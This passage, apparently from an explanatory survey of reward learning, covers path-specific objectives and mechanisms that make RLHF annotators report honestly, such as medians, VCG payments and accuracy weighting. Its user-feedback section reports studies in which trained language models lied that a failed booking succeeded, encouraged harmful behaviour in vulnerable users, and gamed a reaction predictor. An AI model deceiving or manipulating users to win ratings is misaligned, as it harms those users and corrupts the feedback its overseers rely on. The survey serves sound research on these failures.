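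In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. A standard agent pushes the person and earns 10 points. A path-specific agent evaluates its plans as though the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing appears to achieve nothing, and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

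This removes the agent's incentive to change the delicate part, but its actions can still affect that part. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the simulated news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as delicate. Those interests drifted less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They still drifted, though, because even random recommendations change users' interests in this simulation. The method is therefore safe only if unintended effects on the delicate part are unlikely to be harmful.

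It also depends on a causal model. When actions have effects over several steps, the designer can't tell from experiments alone how much of the reward came through each route. That requires a simulator or further assumptions, much as the counterfactual method requires a model of unobserved feedback.

### Language models and user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that language models learn to influence the feedback that trains them. The team repeatedly collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the results. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user who couldn't see that the booking system had returned an error. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, since users who believed this gave better ratings.

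In another setting, the model acted as a therapist, and only some users would reward it for encouraging harmful behavior. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognize them and encourage such behavior in them, while treating the others appropriately. Adding safety data to the training did little to reduce the model's harmful behavior. Filtering the conversations with language-model judges worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Other language models played the users, so the experiments show that a model can learn these strategies in training, but not how often real users would reward them.

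*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder result from a test with real users. Meta trained a model partly to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. In the test, the version with the strongest incentive to earn hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. Users often send a heart at the end of a conversation, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no reason. Its reward came from a fixed predictor fitted to past reactions, so the model was exploiting the predictor without steering what it learned. If Meta refitted the predictor to reactions to the new model, the model's behavior could start to affect its own reward function.

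Neither experiment checked the formal conditions. The tests described here that did apply these methods used a twelve-square grid and a simulated recommender with ten types of user, both far smaller in scale than a deployed language model. A developer could run a rough check by giving different versions of a model to randomly chosen users, fitting a reward function to each group's feedback, and comparing how those functions score the same replies. If the scores differed by more than chance would explain, the learned reward would depend on the model's behavior. The developer would still have to find out whether the model had changed what users wanted or had only shown them different replies to rate.

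## Combining feedback from strategic annotators

Even if an agent can't influence people's feedback, it learns the wrong reward function when those people misreport what they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers use a model for this because human ratings are costly, slow and inconsistent, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). If an annotator prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ for a prompt $x$, the reward model's training loss is

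$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

where $r$ is the predicted reward and $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability. The developer then trains the language model to earn high rewards.

Annotators disagree, but a standard reward model gives each response a single score. An annotator who wants the language model to share her views can therefore gain influence by exaggerating them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators become strategic once they understand how the developer combines their feedback.

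### The mean and the median

Suppose five annotators state how cautious a model should be, and their preferred values are 2, 3, 4, 6 and 10. Each wants the final setting to be as close as possible to their own value. If the developer uses the mean, honest reports give a setting of 5. The annotator who prefers 6 can raise the mean to 6 by reporting 11.

Limiting reports to the range 0 to 10 doesn't make the annotators honest again. In equilibrium, the annotators who want 2, 3 and 4 report 0, and those who want 6 and 10 report 10. The mean is then 4, which is a reasonable compromise, but the reports no longer show what each annotator wants.

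If the developer uses the median, honest reports give a setting of 4, and the annotator at 6 can't change it by reporting 11. She can move the median only by reporting less than 4, which moves it away from her value. The same argument applies in reverse to the annotators below 4, so the median is strategyproof. Groups can't gain by lying together either. To raise the median, they would need someone who prefers 4 or less to report a higher value, and that would move the median further from what that person prefers.

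The guarantee requires a single middle report. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that averaging two middle reports brings back the incentive to lie. If two people want 0 and 1, the person who wants 0 can report −1 to move the average from 0.5 to 0. The economist Hervé Moulin solved this by adding a fictitious voter with a fixed report.

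The median also requires each person to report only once. If the annotator at 6 opens two extra accounts and reports 6 from all three, the median rises to 6.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Most feedback on language models consists of comparisons between answers rather than numerical ratings. If annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, a standard reward model ranks the answers by how many comparisons they win. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it.

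| Annotator | Honest ranking | Ranking when Ann lies |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | A, B, C, D | A, D, C, B |
| Bob | B, A, C, D | B, A, C, D |
| Cora | C, B, A, D | C, B, A, D |
| Comparisons won | A 6, **B 7**, C 5, D 0 | **A 6**, B 5, C 5, D 2 |

Ann makes her favorite answer, A, win by ranking her second choice, B, last. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* recommends rules that are harder to manipulate, such as choosing the answer that beats every other one head to head. If everyone is honest, that answer is B. But Ann's lie produces a cycle in which A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, so she may still gain, depending on how the rule breaks cycles.

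Suppose a voting rule picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, and at least three candidates can win. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that either one fixed voter always gets her favorite of those candidates, or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting.

The theorem doesn't apply to the median in the caution example because it assumes that voters may have any ranking. In that example, preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each annotator has one best value and likes other values less the further they are from it in either direction. An annotator whose best value is 6 can't prefer 2 to 4. If annotators could have such preferences, they could manipulate the median too.

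### Preferences with many dimensions

A developer choosing several features of an answer can take the median of the annotators' reports for each feature separately. This is strategyproof if each annotator's preferences about one feature don't depend on the other features, but they often do. Suppose Ann's ideal answer has 100 words and no headings, but she would want two headings in a 500-word answer. The other two annotators both want 500 words, one with no headings and the other with four. The median length is 500 words whatever Ann reports. If she honestly asks for no headings, the median number of headings is zero, so she does better by asking for two.

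*Straightforward elections, unanimity and phantom voters* (Border and Jordan, 1983) shows that when preferences about different dimensions interact, any strategyproof rule that respects unanimous wishes is dictatorial, even if all preferences have a simple quadratic form.

Annotators can also gain by colluding when there are several dimensions, even if their preferences about them don't interact. Suppose an answer has three features, each with a level from 0 to 1. Three annotators want the levels (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and each wants the result to be as close as possible to their ideal. If they report truthfully, the median for each feature is 1, and the result (1, 1, 1) is at a distance of 1 from each ideal. If all three instead report 2/3 for every feature, the distance falls to about 0.82. No annotator can then gain by breaking the agreement alone, because the other two reports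 keep each median at 2/3.

The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, also extends the median to several dimensions. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that a minority of voters can't move it arbitrarily far, whereas a single voter can move the mean anywhere. But it isn't strategyproof, and they prove that a voter can sometimes shrink her distance from the result by an arbitrarily large factor by lying. This factor is bounded when there are many voters whose reports come independently from the same smooth distribution. A voter gains most from lying when voters disagree mainly along one dimension, and the best lies exaggerate that dimension. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn of a vicious cycle in which voters end up ignoring everything except the most polarized issue.

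### How much harm one annotator can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to RLHF. In its model, each of $k$ annotators gives their own weight to each of $d$ known features of an answer, and values the answer at the weighted sum. Each annotator compares $n$ fixed pairs of answers and usually chooses the one they value more in each pair. A strategic annotator chooses as though they had different weights. The developer wants the policy with the highest average value to the annotators.

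One of their examples has two annotators and two answers. Ann cares only about detail and Bob only about humor, each with a weight of 1. Answer A has 0.5 of each feature, and answer B has 0.75 of detail and no humor.

| | Value of answer A | Value of answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Bob | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | **1** | 0.75 |
| Total if Ann claims to dislike humor | 0.5 | **0.75** |

By claiming a weight of −1 for humor, Ann gets answer B and gains 0.25, while Bob loses 0.5. In a similar example where Bob cares equally about detail and humor, the same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the value to the least satisfied annotator.

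A lie can do far more damage than this. Suppose answer A is worth about 1 to each of ten annotators and nothing to an eleventh. Answer B is worth 0.01 to the eleventh and nothing to the others, and it has an unusual layout that nobody cares about. If the eleventh annotator claims to care about layout ten times as much as the others care about what they like, B looks slightly better than A. Choosing B reduces the total value from about 10 to 0.01. A developer could prevent this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall strength, but Ann's lie about humor would still work.

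### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof RLHF method can, in the worst case, achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible average value, where $k$ is the number of annotators. Suppose each of ten annotators has a different favorite answer, worth 1 to them. They all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each, for a total of 9.9, and every other answer is worth almost nothing to them. A strategyproof method that reliably found such compromises would be a voting rule of the kind that Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved impossible. A strategyproof method has to either follow one annotator, which gives a total of about 1, or choose between two fixed answers, which may both be bad.

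Choosing at random doesn't help. By a later theorem of Gibbard's, a strategyproof random rule can only mix rules of these two types.

### The pessimistic median

To avoid this cost, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. They assume that the developer can set the average level of each feature independently of the others, so that the possible combinations fill a box. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has five steps:

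1. Estimate each annotator's weights from their comparisons.
2. Find all the weights that are statistically plausible for each annotator.
3. Choose one plausible set of weights per annotator and take the median for each feature. Repeat this for every possible choice to get a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its value under the plausible medians that are worst for it.
5. Select the policy with the highest score.

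If the algorithm knew the reported weights exactly, honesty would be a dominant strategy. Because the features are independent, the best policy sets each one to its maximum if its median weight is positive and to its minimum if the median is negative. This amounts to a majority vote on each feature between its maximum and minimum, and no one can gain by voting against their own preference.

With a limited number of comparisons, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. With probability at least $1-\delta$, annotator $i$ can gain at most

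$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

by misreporting, so halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons per annotator. The factor $C$ doesn't depend on the number of comparisons, but it grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. An annotator who slightly likes humor may still want to exaggerate, because the algorithm might otherwise be unsure whether she likes it at all. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that exaggeration of this kind doesn't worsen their guarantee for the final policy.

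The coverage factor $\kappa_i$ is large if some policy would produce features that annotator $i$'s comparisons hardly test. For instance, if the pairs she sees never differ in humor, the algorithm can't learn whether she likes humor. The limit on gains from lying requires good coverage of every possible policy, because a lie could lead the algorithm to choose any of them, but the guarantee for the final policy requires good coverage only of the best policy.

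The assumption that features are independent is essential. Suppose answers A and B from the earlier table are the only ones available, and three annotators have weights of (4, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0) for detail and humor. The medians are (1, 1), so the developer chooses A. The first annotator prefers B and can get it by reporting (4, 0), which changes the medians to (1, 0). Real features are often linked, since a very short answer can't also be very detailed.

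Kleine Buening and colleagues also state that the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. Their proof treats the median weight as approaching the mean, which holds for symmetric distributions but not for skewed ones. Suppose two thirds of annotators give humor a weight of 1 and the rest give it −5. The mean is −1, so the policy with the highest average value minimizes humor, but the median is 1 however many annotators there are. Even where the result holds, comparisons per annotator must grow roughly with the square of the number of annotators to keep estimation error down.

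The paper contains proofs but no experiments. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) adds that ordinary RLHF approaches a separate vote on each issue, which is a strategyproof rule, as annotators' choices become perfectly consistent. Annotators can then misreport which answer they prefer, but not how strongly they prefer it.

### Charging for influence

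Payments offer another way to make honesty the best strategy. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups, such as hospitals with different specialties, that share the cost of fine-tuning one model. Each group reports its size and its reward model. The provider then maximizes the groups' total value minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

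Without payments, lying usually pays. For example, a group that gives every answer some value, but not all the same value, always gains by understating the value of its least favorite answer. Sun and colleagues therefore adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each participant for the loss it causes the others. If $W_{-i}$ is the total value to everyone except group $i$, minus the penalty, group $i$ pays

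$$W_{-i}(\text{model trained without group } i) - W_{-i}(\text{model trained with everyone})$$

In the example with Ann and Bob (ignoring the penalty), an honest Ann gets answer A and pays nothing, because Bob would have chosen A anyway. If she lies to get B, Bob loses 0.5 and she must pay that amount, so her net gain falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The winner of a second-price auction likewise pays what the runner-up loses by not getting the item.

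Reporting both size and preferences honestly is then a dominant strategy. If the provider's version of each reward model is off by at most $\epsilon$ for any answer, a group with $w$ members can gain at most $2w\epsilon$ by misreporting its preferences.

Calculating the exact payments requires an additional training run for every group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can compare checkpoints saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but no longer guarantees honesty. Or it can stop the additional runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may leave the provider owing money to some groups.

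The experiments tested the payments on models based on Llama-2 7B, with one group that valued harmlessness and another that valued humor, and on a similar summarization task. Each group could exaggerate its size or its disagreement with the other group. Either lie gave the group a model it preferred, but the payments made honesty more profitable in every case. Because the provider chose from a fixed set of models, the theorem already implied this outcome, so the experiments mainly show that groups benefit from lying when there are no payments.

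The mechanism assumes that groups can express their preferences in money, and that each group registers once and acts alone. Suppose Ann registers as two groups, each claiming that B is worth 1 and A is worth 0. Either registration alone would outweigh Bob's 0.5, so removing the other wouldn't change the result, and Ann gets B without paying anything. Two real groups could do the same by colluding.

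### Giving accurate annotators more weight

Developers can also reward annotators with influence. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study a system that collects feedback and adjusts each annotator's weight over $T$ rounds. They measure regret, the total extra loss compared with relying on the most accurate annotator from the start. If the system weights everyone equally, regret grows in proportion to $T$. Under their rule for adjusting weights, annotators report truthfully and regret grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, so with 100 times as many rounds, the average regret per round is about a tenth as large.

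Weighting annotators by their accuracy suits questions that have a right answer, such as whether a summary is faithful. If annotators disagree about how funny a model should be, none of them is more accurate than the others, and a developer who gives some of them more weight is choosing whose taste counts more. The rule for updating weights also has to reward honesty. If weights depended on the linear score, for instance, annotators would gain influence by claiming to be certain when they aren't.

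Kleine Buening and colleagues also note that Hao and Duan's annotators care about the estimated reward function, whereas real annotators probably care about what the trained model does. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) criticizes payment schemes for mostly covering a single round of feedback, since workers who return have more ways to misreport for long-term influence.

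Reweighting also depends on annotators keeping the same identity, because those who lose influence could otherwise open new accounts. *Users as Annotators* (2025) addresses feedback from ordinary anonymous users, for whom contracts and test questions are impractical. It uses differences in performance between models to filter and weight users' comparisons.

| Method | Money | Identity | Collusion |
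|---|---|---|---|
| Median on one scale | None | One report per person | No group can gain |
| Pessimistic median | None | One set of comparisons per person | Guarantee covers only individuals |
| VCG payments | Participants can pay and value results in money | One registration per group | Groups can gain together |
| Reweighting by accuracy | None | Lasting accounts | Honesty assumes annotators act separately |

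### Strategy, carelessness and disagreement

The argument that annotators will misreport strategically is based mainly on their incentives. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs, Hao and Duan support their argument with simulations, and Sun and colleagues programmed the lies in their experiment. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect companies, activists and politicians to manipulate algorithms that are easy to game, but note that finding the best lie takes effort, so a small gain may not be worth it. A paid annotator who contributes a tiny share of the data, and doesn't know how the developer will combine it, has little reason to make that effort.

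More direct evidence of errors comes from *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa et al., 2025), which found substantial noise in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences published by Anthropic. Removing the comparisons that its method identified as mislabeled significantly improved the models trained on the rest. But this doesn't show that anyone lied. An annotator may choose the worse answer because she is in a hurry, misreads it, or honestly disagrees with the majority.

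These causes call for different remedies. If annotators pick the wrong answer at random 20% of the time, a 70% majority for an answer shrinks to 62%, but the same answer still wins. More data or a correction for random error can deal with such mistakes. Strategic errors all push in one direction, so more data from the same people doesn't remove them. Discarding unusual comparisons may reduce both kinds of error, but it also removes honest minority opinions.

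A developer could test whether annotators are rating strategically by telling some of them, chosen at random, that it will use the mean of their ratings, and telling the others that it will use the median. Carelessness and honest disagreement should be about the same in both groups. If ratings are more extreme in the group told about the mean, some annotators are probably exaggerating on purpose.
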